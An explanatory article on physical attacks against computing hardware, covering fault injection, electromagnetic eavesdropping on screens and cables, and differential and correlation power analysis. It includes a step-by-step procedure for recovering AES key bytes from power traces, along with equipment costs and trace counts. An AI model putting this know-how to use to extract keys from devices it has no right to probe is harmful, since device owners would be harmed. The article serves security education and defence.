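# Fault injection, electromagnetic emanations and power analysis as attacks on computing hardware

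## How physical attacks differ from attacks on software

A physical attack on a computer targets the hardware rather than the program it runs. Some attackers take measurements while the hardware is working, such as the current it draws or the radio waves it emits, and use them to infer the data inside. Others disturb the hardware, with a brief dip in its supply voltage or a pulse of laser light, so that it makes a mistake they can exploit. Smart cards were the classic target because the person carrying a bank card may also want to break its security. Phones, servers and AI chips are made of the same kinds of transistor and are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack.

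The problem is easiest to see in a device whose software has no bugs. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) specifies a small one in under twenty lines of pseudocode. It stores a backup encryption key, releases the key to anyone who enters the right short PIN, and refuses all further attempts after ten wrong guesses in a row. If the PIN has four random digits, a thief who tries ten of the 10,000 possibilities has a one in a thousand chance of getting the key.

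Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, showed how to prove that a real device meets a specification of this sort. They verified four devices, including a password hasher, with proofs that cover everything from the specification through the C code and machine instructions to the digital gates and wires. The proofs establish secrecy as well as correctness. For a device that checks PINs, the secrecy proof uses an emulator that has no access to the PIN and can only submit guesses to an ideal version of the device. If the emulator can reproduce every signal on the real device's output wires at every clock cycle, those signals reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows. Suppose the code compares PINs with the standard C function that stops at the first mismatch. If the stored PIN is 1337, the guess 1234 fails slightly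 later than the guess 0000. The emulator receives only the result that both guesses failed, so it cannot reproduce the delay, and the proof fails, which alerts the developer to the leak.

Proofs like these assume that the circuit carries out each step as its model predicts and that it has no outputs besides those in the model. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, state both assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions, and they note that their secrecy result holds only for the channels the model includes. Athalye and colleagues likewise exclude radio emission, temperature and power draw from their threat model, because they are concerned with an attacker who has taken over the host computer remotely.

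Someone with physical access to the PIN device can break either assumption without changing the program. If a disturbance makes the processor skip the comparison, the device releases the key for any guess. If it stops the counter from going up, the ten-guess limit no longer applies and the attacker can find the PIN in at most 10,000 guesses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, find another vulnerable point in a similar PIN routine, the single instruction that loads the failure code as the return value. If the current drawn during the comparison depends on the stored digits, the supply line also carries information about them, although no specification lists it as an output.

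The ten-guess limit is an example of a logical guarantee, a property that engineers prove or design at the level of programs, protocols or mathematics, assuming the hardware behaves as specified. A physical attack leaves the theorem behind such a guarantee true but makes it inapplicable to the machine under attack. Some guarantees may still partly hold after such an attack.

### Measuring, disturbing and exploiting bugs

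Measuring a device's power consumption or electromagnetic emanations is a passive attack. The device keeps working normally, so its behavior doesn't reveal the attacker. Fault injection is active, and it tends to cause crashes and wrong results that a sensor or a log may catch. Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, a survey of more than 50 papers, and separate both kinds from attacks that run wholly in software. Mishra and Sahay (2025), in *Modern Hardware Security*, count fault injection as an active form of side-channel attack, but it is more common, and clearer, to use "side channel" only for what the attacker measures.

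An ordinary software exploit relies on a mistake in the program, and patching that mistake stops the exploit. Liu and colleagues stress that fault injection doesn't need an existing mistake, since the fault itself creates the bug while the program runs.

Timing attacks share features with both physical and software attacks. They exploit a physical quantity, the duration of a computation, but an attacker can often measure it across a network. NetSpectre, one of the attacks that Mishra and Sahay review, extracts data from a remote machine without running any code on it, though slowly. Timing attacks are closer to software attacks in their remedy, because a programmer can write code whose duration does not depend on secrets. The PIN example shows that this property can even be proved, at least for simple processors. Nobody can control current as directly, since a programmer can fix how many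 cycles a comparison takes but not how much charge moves in each cycle.

Passive attacks usually aim to recover a cipher key, a short random number that determines how an encryption algorithm scrambles data. Nobody can practically unscramble the data without the key, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. An owner who encrypts terabytes under it therefore needs to keep only the key's 32 bytes secret. The key's small size also helps the attacker, because a leak of one bit per second would reveal it in a little over four minutes, while a terabyte would take about 250,000 years.

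### Why a chip leaks

Transistor gates and the wires between them act as small capacitors, and a chip represents a bit by charging or discharging one. To raise a node of capacitance C to the supply voltage V, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half is stored on the node and half turns to heat in the transistors. When the node falls back to zero, the stored half turns to heat as well. Each switch, up or down, therefore dissipates about ½CV², while a node that keeps its value dissipates very little. For a wire of one picofarad at one volt, each switch dissipates about half a picojoule.

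The current thus depends on which bits change, and two counts account for most of the effect. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of ones in it, and the Hamming distance between two values is the number of positions in which they differ. The bytes 10101010 and 01010101 each have a weight of 4, and the distance between them is 8. Overwriting one with the other on eight one-picofarad wires dissipates 4 picojoules, while overwriting 10101010 with 10101011 switches a single wire and dissipates half a picojoule. Distance suits a register that goes directly from one value to the next, and weight suits wires that return to zero in between.

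Recording the effect takes little equipment. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, put a resistor in the ground line of a smart card and read the voltage with an oscilloscope. A recording of power or emission over time is called a trace. Theirs covers about 3 milliseconds at 100 million samples per second, or about 300,000 samples. A reader can pick out the ten rounds of the card's encryption routine by eye.

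Single bits are harder to see. Kocher and colleagues collected 4,000 traces from the card and compared the readings at the instant it computed a particular intermediate byte. The readings averaged 116.9 units when the byte's last bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both cases, so the two groups largely overlap. The signal-to-noise ratio in this setting is the variance of the data-dependent part of a measurement divided by the variance of the rest. (In communications, it means signal power over noise power.) Two equally likely levels 5 units apart have a variance of 2.5², or 6.25, and the rest has a variance of about 104, so the ratio is about 0.06.

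Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio, so 0.06 is about −12 dB. Averaging 100 traces that share the same bit value cuts the variance of independent noise a hundredfold. This adds 20 dB, which puts the signal about 8 dB above the noise. Noise therefore increases the number of traces an attacker must collect, but it does not by itself remove the leak.

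### Why a chip errs

A clock sets the pace of most digital circuits. At each clock edge, storage elements called flip-flops capture whatever value is on their inputs, and between edges the signals travel through logic gates to the next row of flip-flops. The result is right only if the signals arrive in time:

T ≥ t(output) + t(logic) + t(setup)

Here T is the clock period, t(output) is the time a flip-flop takes to output its value, t(logic) is the delay along the slowest path, and t(setup) is how long the input must be steady before the clock edge. At one gigahertz, T is 1 nanosecond. If the other three terms add up to 0.9 nanoseconds, the circuit works with 0.1 nanoseconds to spare.

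A dip in the supply voltage can use up that margin. *GlitchLab* (2026), a paper on automating voltage attacks, explains that lower voltage weakens the transistors. Weaker transistors take longer to pass a signal on, and if the dip stretches all three delays by 15 percent, the total becomes 1.035 nanoseconds and the flip-flop captures an old value. It may also catch a voltage halfway between 0 and 1 and then settle unpredictably to either. An early clock edge has the same effect by shortening T, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which the two methods produced identical faults. Both methods are hard to get right because a disturbance can be too weak to matter or so strong that the device resets. The attacker has to search for a combination of depth, timing and duration between those extremes.

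Light can cause a fault without a missed timing deadline. According to Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, photons with enough energy knock electrons loose in the silicon. The electric field inside a transistor junction sweeps the electrons one way and the positive "holes" they leave behind the other way, and the resulting pulse of current disturbs the logic or a stored bit. Radiation can also do this by accident. Liu and colleagues mention an electronic voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes, which they attribute to a cosmic ray. One flipped bit would account for the error, since 4,096 is 2¹².

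Hamming distance matters for errors as well as for leaks. Liu and colleagues harden their PIN routine by returning 10101010 for success and 01010101 for failure, because they reason that no realistic fault would flip all eight bits. This protects the returned value against a stray bit flip, but it doesn't help against a fault that skips the comparison, because the program then returns the success code by its normal route.

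### A ladder of access

How much physical attacks matter depends on how close the attacker can get to the hardware. Access can be divided into four levels: software access only, being near the device, touching the board, and opening the chip package.

On the *software only* rung, the attacker runs code on the machine or sends it requests. The attacker needs only an ordinary computer and can keep trying until someone blocks the account, though logs and monitoring may reveal the attack. Because the rungs sort attacks by the access they need, this one also includes attacks that cause physical faults. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip over and over, in some experiments as few as 139,000 times, until cells in neighboring rows lose their charge. Shepherd and colleagues describe attacks on phones in which a program with administrator rights used the phone's own power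 management to lower the processor's voltage until it made errors.

*Nearby* means within range of a machine's emissions, in the same room or beyond the wall, but not touching the machine. The attacker needs an antenna, a receiver and enough time for the wanted signal to recur. Listening leaves no mark on the machine, so the risk to the attacker is that somebody notices them or their equipment. This level of access is mainly useful for measuring. The coils that Liu and colleagues describe for causing faults with electromagnetic pulses have to sit close to the chip, so in practice they require the next level of access.

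*Touching the board* covers everything an attacker can do with wires and probes when the case is open but the chip is still in its package. Liu and colleagues put the tools for voltage and clock disturbance at $50 to $600 and those for electromagnetic pulses at $4,000 to more than $10,000. The time needed varies widely. Kocher and colleagues took 125 seconds in total to recover a complete key from a programmable chip by measuring its power. In a set of voltage attacks on a phone-class processor that Shepherd and colleagues review, only about one attempt in 200 succeeded, and each series of experiments ran for 17 to 21 hours. The effects usually vanish when the device restarts, so an attack is most likely to be discovered while it is under way, when a machine is missing, switched off or open.

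In attacks with the *package opened*, the attacker removes the chip's casing to reach the silicon. The University of Cambridge's *Semi-Invasive Attacks* distinguishes methods that only need the chip exposed, such as laser attacks, from fully invasive ones, which need far more expensive equipment. Liu and colleagues put the price of laser tools at $500 to more than $50,000, and Shepherd and colleagues put the ion beams that cut and rewire a circuit at more than $100,000. Plin used a setup worth about $250,000 to extract a test secret from the RP2350, a hardened microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. Finding the right spot on the chip involved five comparisons of its faint light emission, each of which took about 11 hours of imaging. Opening a package leaves obvious evidence and can destroy the chip, along with the only copy of the secret.

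An attacker does not always need the most expensive method. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports five attacks on the secret in an earlier version of the same microcontroller. One used a laser and another used an ion beam, but two worked on unmodified chips, one by disturbing the voltage and the other with electromagnetic pulses.

Certifiers also consider more than price. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), evaluators score an attack on elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. They score finding the attack and carrying it out separately, then add the two scores. The split matters to anyone guarding a machine, because a patient attacker can do the slow part at home on purchased copies. Plin followed this order, mapping the chip with test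 firmware before attacking the locked configuration. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers larger equipment in protective housings and adds another factor, the window of opportunity. In a guarded building, that window may be only minutes alone with the machine, even for an attacker with ample money.

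## Electromagnetic emanations and how far away they can be read

A compromising emanation is an unintended signal that carries the information a piece of equipment is processing. Wi-Fi signals are excluded because they are meant to carry data, which can be encrypted before transmission. Ordinary radio interference is also unintended, but it may contain no useful information. In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), van Eck distinguished two parts of a computer terminal's emissions. The clock signal, which doesn't depend on the data, produces narrow lines in the radio spectrum that can disturb a neighbor's television but reveal only the clock's rate. Signals that depend on the data, especially the video signal sent to the screen, spread over broad bands, and a receiver can reconstruct the picture from them. TEMPEST, originally a US government cover name, is now the general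 term for studying such leaks and protecting against them.

### How a wire becomes an antenna

A wire emits a brief electromagnetic impulse whenever the current in it starts or stops. An impulse lasting one nanosecond, for example, spreads most of its energy over all frequencies from zero to 1 gigahertz (Kuhn, *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, 2006). Circuit-board traces and cables act as small antennas. Van Eck noted that even the power cord can radiate data, because it picks up signals from the circuits next to it.

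A steady stream of data produces a more orderly spectrum than a single impulse. If a wire carries the values x[0], x[1], x[2] and so on, each lasting a time T and each with the pulse shape p, the signal and its spectrum are:

x(t) = Σ x[n] p(t − nT)

X(f) = P(f) · Σ x[n] e^(−j2πfnT)

Only the sum in the second line depends on the data. Raising the frequency f by 1/T rotates each term by a whole number of turns, which leaves it unchanged, so the sum repeats every 1/T. Copies of the same information therefore appear around every multiple (harmonic) of the clock rate. The factor P(f) only makes some copies stronger than others.

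*Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking* (Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) applies this to computer screens. A screen of 1280 by 720 pixels takes 1650 by 750 pixel times per frame, including blank margins. At 60 frames a second, this makes 74.25 million pixels per second, and the researchers found a readable copy of the picture around the fifth harmonic, at 371.25 megahertz. The signal resembles a radio station's modulated carrier wave, although nobody designed it to be one. Kuhn notes that the eavesdropper uses the radio only as a tunable filter, to select a copy in a quiet part of the spectrum.

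Engineers try to suppress these fields by sending each fast signal down a pair of wires as opposite changes in voltage. If one wire carries V + s(t) and the other V − s(t), the sum is a constant 2V and nothing leaks. *Deep-TEMPEST* (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) shows how a tiny mismatch spoils this cancellation in an HDMI cable. If the second wire lags by a time δ, the sum becomes 2V + s(t) − s(t − δ), which leaves a short pulse after every change in the data.

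### Near field and far field

The distance at which a source's field settles into ordinary radio waves depends on its size. For an antenna whose largest dimension is D, at a wavelength λ, the conventional boundary of the far field is:

R = 2D²/λ

The far field of a source begins at roughly 2D²/λ, where D is the length of the source and λ is the wavelength. At 350 megahertz the wavelength is 86 centimeters, so this boundary is 21 centimeters from a 30-centimeter cable inside a laptop and a little over 5 meters from a 1.5-meter monitor cable. The formula fails for sources much smaller than a wavelength. For a one-centimeter chip it gives a quarter of a millimeter, but the strong local fields around any small source extend to roughly λ/2π, which is 14 centimeters at this frequency.

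In the far field, power falls with the square of distance, so doubling the distance reduces the signal by 6 dB. Very close to a small loop of current, the magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance reduces the signal by 18 dB. A near-field probe must therefore be within centimeters of its target, but it can single out one cable or one corner of a chip, while a distant antenna receives the sum of everything that radiates. Steep losses also explain some short attack ranges. For example, *Tracking without Seeing* (2026) puts the range of attacks that read images from embedded cameras at about a meter.

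### Teleprinters, terminals and laptops

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted their main teleprinter links with one-time tapes, rolls of random key that operators used only once. Used properly, this method gives perfect secrecy. The Bell 131-B2 machine mixed the key with the message. Jeffrey Friedman told its history in *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article from the US National Security Agency, which declassified it in 2007.

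In 1943 a researcher testing a 131-B2 encryption machine at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work in the field, so it put Bell's engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 meters) from its own cipher center. They recorded signals for about an hour and, three or four hours later, produced about 75 percent of the plain text.

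Bell built a shielded and filtered version, but it overheated and was hard to maintain, and the Signal Corps rejected it. Commanders were instead advised to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter. Taken literally, that zone extended only about 50 feet from the machine, and Bell had just read live traffic from well beyond that. The problem was then forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same model about a quarter of a mile down its signal line. The new rule called for a controlled zone of 200 feet in all directions, a figure Friedman called quite arbitrary.

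Attempts to suppress the machines' emanations often succeeded only in part. Engineers modified teleprinters so that all the relays for a character moved at once, producing one spike instead of five small ones. The spike's size still varied with the character, presumably because it grew with the number of relays that moved, and analysts could still read it quickly. The modified machines leaked something like the Hamming weight of the character's bits, as described in the previous section, instead of the individual bits.

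Van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's laboratories, showed that outsiders could read these emanations too. He added about $15 worth of parts to an ordinary television to steady the picture, and got a clear image of a terminal's screen from about 50 meters away. For terminals in metal cases, the limit was about 10 meters. He also worked from a car parked outside an office and from a van in London, where many people saw his team but nobody asked what they were doing.

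Van Eck's often-repeated estimate of 1 kilometer is an extrapolation. It is 20 times the distance he measured, which in free space requires 26 dB more signal. He expected at least 10 dB from a directional antenna and up to 3 dB from reflections. The remaining 13 dB or so rests on his observation that the terminals radiated most strongly between the television bands, where his receiver could not tune.

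Kuhn repeated the work with better instruments and newer screens. On a cathode-ray tube, the intercepted picture showed only the vertical edges of letters, where the electron beam switched on or off, but the text remained legible. In *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004), Kuhn found a Toshiba laptop easier to read than modern tubes, although many people had expected flat panels to be safe because they use low voltages and have no electron beam. He moved a small near-field probe around the laptop and traced the signal to the cable in the hinge, which carried about a gigabit per second to the screen.

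That cable radiated about 150 billionths of a watt. From 3 meters away, Kuhn could read the text from a single frame. From 10 meters, through three plasterboard walls and in a building with more than a hundred other computers, he could read a text window after averaging 12 frames, or 160 milliseconds of signal. The field there was 18 dB weaker than at 3 meters, with distance accounting for about 10 dB of the drop and each wall for 2 to 3 dB.

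### How repetition extends the range

Screens are good targets because the computer sends the same picture again and again. As with power traces, averaging K aligned recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of K. Since power in free space falls with the square of distance, the range grows by a factor of √K.

An unchanging screen refreshed at 60 hertz repeats the same frame 600 times in ten seconds. Averaging those frames improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 28 dB, enough to read the screen from about 24 times as far away. Kuhn's laptop, which was readable at 3 meters from a single frame, would then be readable at about 73 meters if nothing stood in the way and the noise stayed the same.

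Buildings reduce this gain considerably. Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), cites a model of office interiors in which field strength is inversely proportional to distance^1.65, and signal power to distance^3.3. Under that model, averaging 600 frames extends the range only about 7 times, to 21 meters for the laptop. Close to a small source, where power falls with the sixth power of distance, the same averaging less than triples the range, so longer recording will not make a chip that leaks only at a few centimeters readable from the street.

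The recorded frames also have to line up. By Kuhn's formula, aligning 600 frames of a 1280 by 720 screen to within half a pixel requires knowing the refresh rate to better than one part in a billion. Crystal oscillators drift by more than that within seconds, which in 2005 limited averaging with a manually adjusted receiver to fewer than 1,000 frames. But an eavesdropper with enough memory can record everything and find the exact rate afterward by comparing the frames.

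If a computation never repeats, the eavesdropper has only one recording to work with (K = 1). An eavesdropper who needs 600 frames to read a screen from 73 meters would have to capture a one-time event from 3 meters, or gain 28 dB from better antennas and quieter receivers. Bell's engineers read most of the Varick Street traffic from across the street even though it did not repeat. One pass was enough because teleprinters were slow and their relays produced large spikes.

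Many computations that look unique still contain something that repeats. A server may encrypt different data each time with the same key, which lets an attacker combine the recordings statistically. Kuhn cites a 2002 attack that used an antenna 5 meters away to recover secret parameters from an encryption module inside a closed server. He also notes that his limits on averaging do not apply to malicious software that deliberately broadcasts data through a machine's emissions. Such software could repeat a secret as often as the listener needed.

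### Screens and cables in 2025 and 2026

Newer video links are harder to eavesdrop on. DisplayPort, which many current monitors use, scrambles its pixel data with a long digital pattern, so the older methods return an image of random noise. But a receiver can reproduce the pattern, because it isn't secret. In *Eavesdropping risks of the DisplayPort video interface* (2023), Erdeljan synchronized a copy of the scrambler with the target and compared the received signal with the waveform expected for each color. He recovered clearly readable text from 8 meters, with a receiver whose bandwidth was a tenth of the link's bit rate. The basic attack relies on the picture consisting mainly of a few colors, as text usually does. Erdeljan and Kuhn published a journal version, *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on DisplayPort*, in 2026, with recordings made at 5 and 8 meters.

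Neural networks have made it easier to turn a poor signal into legible text. HDMI encodes each 8-bit color value in 10 bits, and a cheap receiver captures far too little bandwidth to recover those bits individually. Fernández and colleagues trained a network on pairs of original screens and intercepted signals to estimate which plausible screen would have produced a given signal. Text-recognition software got about 92 percent of characters wrong without the network, 35 percent with it, and 30 percent when the researchers first trained the network on simulated signals.

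The antenna was close to the cable, so the experiment doesn't show that neural networks increase range. The network also depends on its training. In one example with a different screen resolution and tuning frequency, half the characters came out wrong. The patterns it learned from typical screens help with ordinary text, but they would be of little use against a random key, where every value is equally likely.

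The equipment has become cheap and quick to use. In *Improved Video Eavesdropping using Pixel Clock Tracking and Complex-Domain Averaging*, O'Connell and Kuhn produced live video from a Raspberry Pi's HDMI cable with an off-the-shelf software radio that captured 16 megahertz of spectrum. Hyeda and colleagues displayed Brazil's official voting interface on ordinary monitors and read the selected candidate's number, live, through a masonry wall. Searching five harmonics took them 10 seconds. But the antenna was only about 45 centimeters from the screen, and they have not yet tested a real voting machine.

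A different kind of attack, reported in September 2026, works at much longer distances. *Even Concrete Walls Can't Stop This Headphone Eavesdropping Attack* (Leong, 2026) describes researchers who beamed a radio signal at headphones and landline phones and picked up their audio from tens of meters away, through solid walls. The full title of *Injected and Leaked* (2026) indicates that the method relies on nonlinear hardware. In such hardware, the injected signal can mix with the internal one and carry it back out. Because the attacker supplies the power, the range is little guide to how far away passive listening works, and a defender can look for the transmitter.

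### Too fast, too quiet or too crowded

People who doubt that the threat is practical often argue that modern equipment's signals change too fast to follow, are too weak to detect, or can't be separated from those of nearby equipment. Each argument has some merit, but less for screens than for other targets.

A fast signal alone doesn't protect a screen, because an eavesdropper needs only one copy of the information around one harmonic, and a blurred copy is enough for text. Speed better protects data that lacks the structure of text on a screen. Fernández and colleagues sampled 50 megahertz of a signal carrying more than a gigabit per second and concluded that nobody could recover the exact bits from that sample. They mention a receiver with 3.2 gigahertz of bandwidth, which costs over $25,000. A state could easily afford one, but the wider band would also let in more interference.

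Equipment can comply with interference rules and still emit signals that an eavesdropper can read, although compliance is the usual basis for claiming that it is quiet. The rules are meant to protect radio listeners from annoyance, and an eavesdropper can work with much weaker signals. All of van Eck's terminals met the limits then under discussion. Kuhn calculates that CISPR 22, the international standard for office equipment, allows impulses equivalent to about 0.5 milliwatts in a 50-megahertz band. The signals he read in his own demonstrations were between 10 and 240 nanowatts, so a device could radiate about 2,000 times as much as the strongest of them and remain legal.

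In the 1950s, US rules let a station hide its signals by running ten teleprinters at once instead of controlling a 200-foot zone. Van Eck found that this approach didn't work for terminals, since even two units of the same model radiate most strongly at different frequencies. Kuhn adds that no two clock crystals run at exactly the same rate. When an eavesdropper averages the signal at one computer's frame rate, the picture from an identical computer beside it rolls across the image and blurs into a uniform background. Averaging requires a repeated signal, so running many machines together should still help hide data that is sent only once.

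The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, wrote in a memo released by Senator Wyden's office (2026) that data centers have some protection because many machines run at once and outsiders are kept at a distance. It added that nobody has established how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real conditions, and that ordinary hacking usually gives a spy the data more directly. The last point is weaker when the target is well defended against hacking. Data center processors are also not immune in principle. *Kraken* (2026), for example, examines attacks on neural networks through both near-field and far-field emissions.

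### Red and black equipment

Emanations are most damaging when they reach a wire that leaves the building. *Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003) retells a case from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former scientist at the British security service MI5. In 1960 Britain wanted to know France's position on the British application to join the European Economic Community, but British codebreakers had failed to break the French diplomatic cipher. British scientists tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London and found that, along with the encrypted signal, it carried a faint copy of the plain text, which had leaked through the cipher machine.

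Military systems limit what emanations reveal through red/black separation, which keeps red equipment, which handles secrets in plain form, apart from black equipment, which handles only ciphertext or data that was never secret. Filters and shields keep red signals off black wires, and only black wires go outside. Even an eavesdropper who reads a black cable's emanations perfectly therefore gets only data the sender was willing to transmit. The cipher machine needs the most careful testing because it connects to both red and black equipment. Separation doesn't reduce the red equipment's own emanations, so that equipment still needs shielding or distance from eavesdroppers.

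How much shielding is enough is difficult for a civilian buyer to determine, because the military limits are secret. Kuhn argued in 2005 that this secrecy confines the market to a few defense contractors, leaves customers unable to judge what they are buying and discourages academic research. He proposed a public limit and showed how he derived it. His attacker is 30 meters away at a quiet site, behind a thin wall, with an array of antennas small enough to hide in a vehicle, and averages 32 frames. The strongest permissible field, measured 1 meter from the device over a 50-megahertz band, is then:

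0 (target signal-to-noise ratio) + 30 (distance) + 5 (wall) + 27 + 10 (receiver noise) − 16 (antenna) − 15 (averaging) = 41 dBµV/m

Kuhn's limit, expressed in decibels relative to one microvolt per meter, is 61 dB stricter than CISPR 22, a factor of about 1,000 in distance. He concludes that the existing standard allows pulses that someone could receive kilometers away under ideal conditions. He allowed for averaging over 32 frames, assuming that an attacker who still saw nothing would struggle to tune in. That figure now looks low because software can do much of the tuning. Allowing for 600 frames would lower the limit by another 13 dB, and Kuhn's original limit was already close to the lowest level that standard test equipment could measure.

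According to the Congressional Research Service memo, the technical specifications were still not public in January 2026, two decades after the proposal, and the current US standard for cryptographic modules does not mention TEMPEST, though its predecessor did. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, to investigate what more the government could publish and what it would cost to build protection into consumer devices.

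## Recovering secret keys from power consumption

Power analysis recovers secrets by statistically analyzing a device's power consumption, and the same methods work on its electromagnetic emissions. A device normally uses one key on many different messages, and each use produces a slightly different trace. Comparing the traces can reveal the key even when no single trace does.

In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun described how to recover secret keys from a device's power consumption with equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. They had already extracted keys from almost 50 products.

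### Reading operations off one trace

In simple power analysis, the attacker looks at a trace and reads off what the device did. A standard example is RSA, a public-key algorithm in which the device raises a number to a secret exponent. A common method goes through the exponent's bits from left to right, squaring the running result for every bit and also multiplying it by the original number if the bit is 1. In a trace that Kocher and colleagues published in 2011, multiplications drew more power than squarings, so each 1 appears as a low bump followed by a taller one, and each 0 as a low bump alone. An attacker who can tell the bumps apart can read the key from the trace of a single decryption.

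Any program that takes different paths depending on a secret is open to the same attack, including a PIN check that stops at the first wrong digit. Programmers can remove most of these differences by making the device execute the same instructions whatever the secret is, although this can slow the program down. Even then, two runs of a routine can take the same total time but draw visibly different amounts of power, as Kocher and colleagues show.

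### The differential attack on one key byte

Differential power analysis finds differences that are too small to see in a single trace. AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, is a convenient example. In its 128-bit version the key has 16 bytes. The first round combines each message byte X with one key byte K by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives a 1 wherever the two bytes' bits differ. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table S, called the S-box:

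I = S[X ⊕ K]

The attacker knows X and the table but not K, and proceeds as follows.

1. Record a few thousand traces while the device encrypts different known messages under the same key.
2. Guess a value for the first key byte, from 0 to 255.
3. For each trace, calculate I from the guess and the message byte, and note its last bit.
4. Sort the traces into two groups, those with a predicted 1 and those with a predicted 0.
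5. Average each group at every instant and subtract one average from the other.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other 255 guesses, and keep the guess with the largest spike in its difference.

On the smart card that Kocher and colleagues attacked, the correct first byte was 103. Suppose one of the message bytes is also 103. For the guess 103, exclusive-or gives 0 and the table's entry for 0 is 99, an odd number, so the predicted bit is 1. For the guess 104, exclusive-or gives 15 and the table's entry is 118, an even number, so the predicted bit is 0. The same trace therefore goes into different groups for the two guesses, but only the prediction for 103 matches what the card computed.

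When the guess is right, the two groups differ in that bit, and their averages show the 5-unit gap described earlier at the moment the card computes the byte. When the guess is wrong, the traces are sorted almost at random and the averages converge. With 2,000 traces in each group and a standard deviation of about 10.7 units, chance alone would produce a difference of only about 0.34 units, so a 5-unit gap is unmistakable. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance when the card computes the byte, because the gap appears as a spike at that moment. Wrong guesses can produce smaller spikes because their predictions are partly correlated with the right ones.

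The attacker then repeats the search for the other 15 bytes, using the same traces. That takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Without power measurements, the attacker couldn't search for the bytes separately, because later steps of the cipher mix them, and a key with 15 correct bytes gives output as useless as any other wrong key. Power measurements let the attacker check each guess against a step that comes before the mixing. On the smart card, the spikes had disappeared by the second round. An attacker who sees only the encrypted output can work backward from the last round instead, as Kocher and colleagues did with a programmable chip.

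The same approach worked on DES, the older standard that many smart cards used in the 1990s. DES feeds its key into eight tables, six bits at a time, so each search has only 64 guesses. *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards* (Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan, 1999) found that each additional bit that changed on a card's internal data lines raised the measured voltage by about 6.5 millivolts. With 1,300 traces, the correct guess produced spikes twice as large as those from an incorrect guess.

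### Correlation and the number of traces

Sorting by one bit treats the other seven bits of the byte as noise. Correlation power analysis uses all eight. Brkić's *Power Analysis Attacks 101* traces the method to a 2004 paper by Brier, Clavier and Olivier. For each guess, the attacker predicts the Hamming weight of the whole byte, or the Hamming distance from the value it replaces. The attacker calculates the correlation ρ between the predictions and the measurements, and keeps the guess with the strongest correlation. The Hamming weight of a random byte has a variance of 2, of which each bit contributes 0.25. If all eight bits leak equally, predicting the whole byte therefore captures eight times as much signal variance as predicting one bit. The gain is smaller if the leakage model, the formula linking data to power, fits the chip poorly.

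The correlation also determines how many traces the attacker needs. A measured correlation r fluctuates around its true value, but the quantity ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)) has a nearly normal distribution with variance 1/(n−3), where n is the number of traces. The right guess has a true correlation of ρ and a wrong one has a correlation close to zero. The difference between the two transformed values therefore has a variance of about 2/(n−3). Requiring that difference to be z standard deviations gives:

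n = 3 + 8(z / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)))²

At z = 3.72, a particular wrong guess has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one. Reaching that level takes about 2,750 traces if ρ is 0.1 and about 277,000 if ρ is 0.01. For the single bit on the smart card, the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, and the formula gives about 470 traces. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000, more than they needed, which is why their spikes stand out clearly.

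A full AES key involves 16 × 255 = 4,080 wrong guesses, any of which could score higher than the correct one by chance. To get all 16 bytes right with 99 percent probability, an attacker would need a z of about 4.6 and roughly 50 percent more traces. The attacker can instead keep several candidates for each doubtful byte and test the resulting keys on a known message.

### Training on an identical device

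Differential and correlation attacks assume little about the target beyond a simple rule for how it leaks. In a profiled attack, the attacker first learns the rule from another device of the same type, with a key the attacker knows or can set. Mishra and Sahay describe the usual form, the template attack, which records the mean and variance of the power consumption for different secret values. The attacker then finds the template that best fits the target's traces. A single trace may be enough, even on some devices protected against ordinary differential and correlation attacks. In 1999, Kocher and colleagues reported an automated version that found the DES keys of most smart cards from fewer than 15 traces.

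The practice device can be a different product from the target. Roche (2025), of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, described an attack on Google's Titan security key, a small device that proves its owner's identity when they log in to an account. The NinjaLab team and a colleague developed the attack on a smart card with a similar chip, then used what they had learned to find the informative parts of the Titan's signal. They needed 6,000 traces from the Titan, which took about six hours to record.

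### Why noise is not enough, and how key limits help

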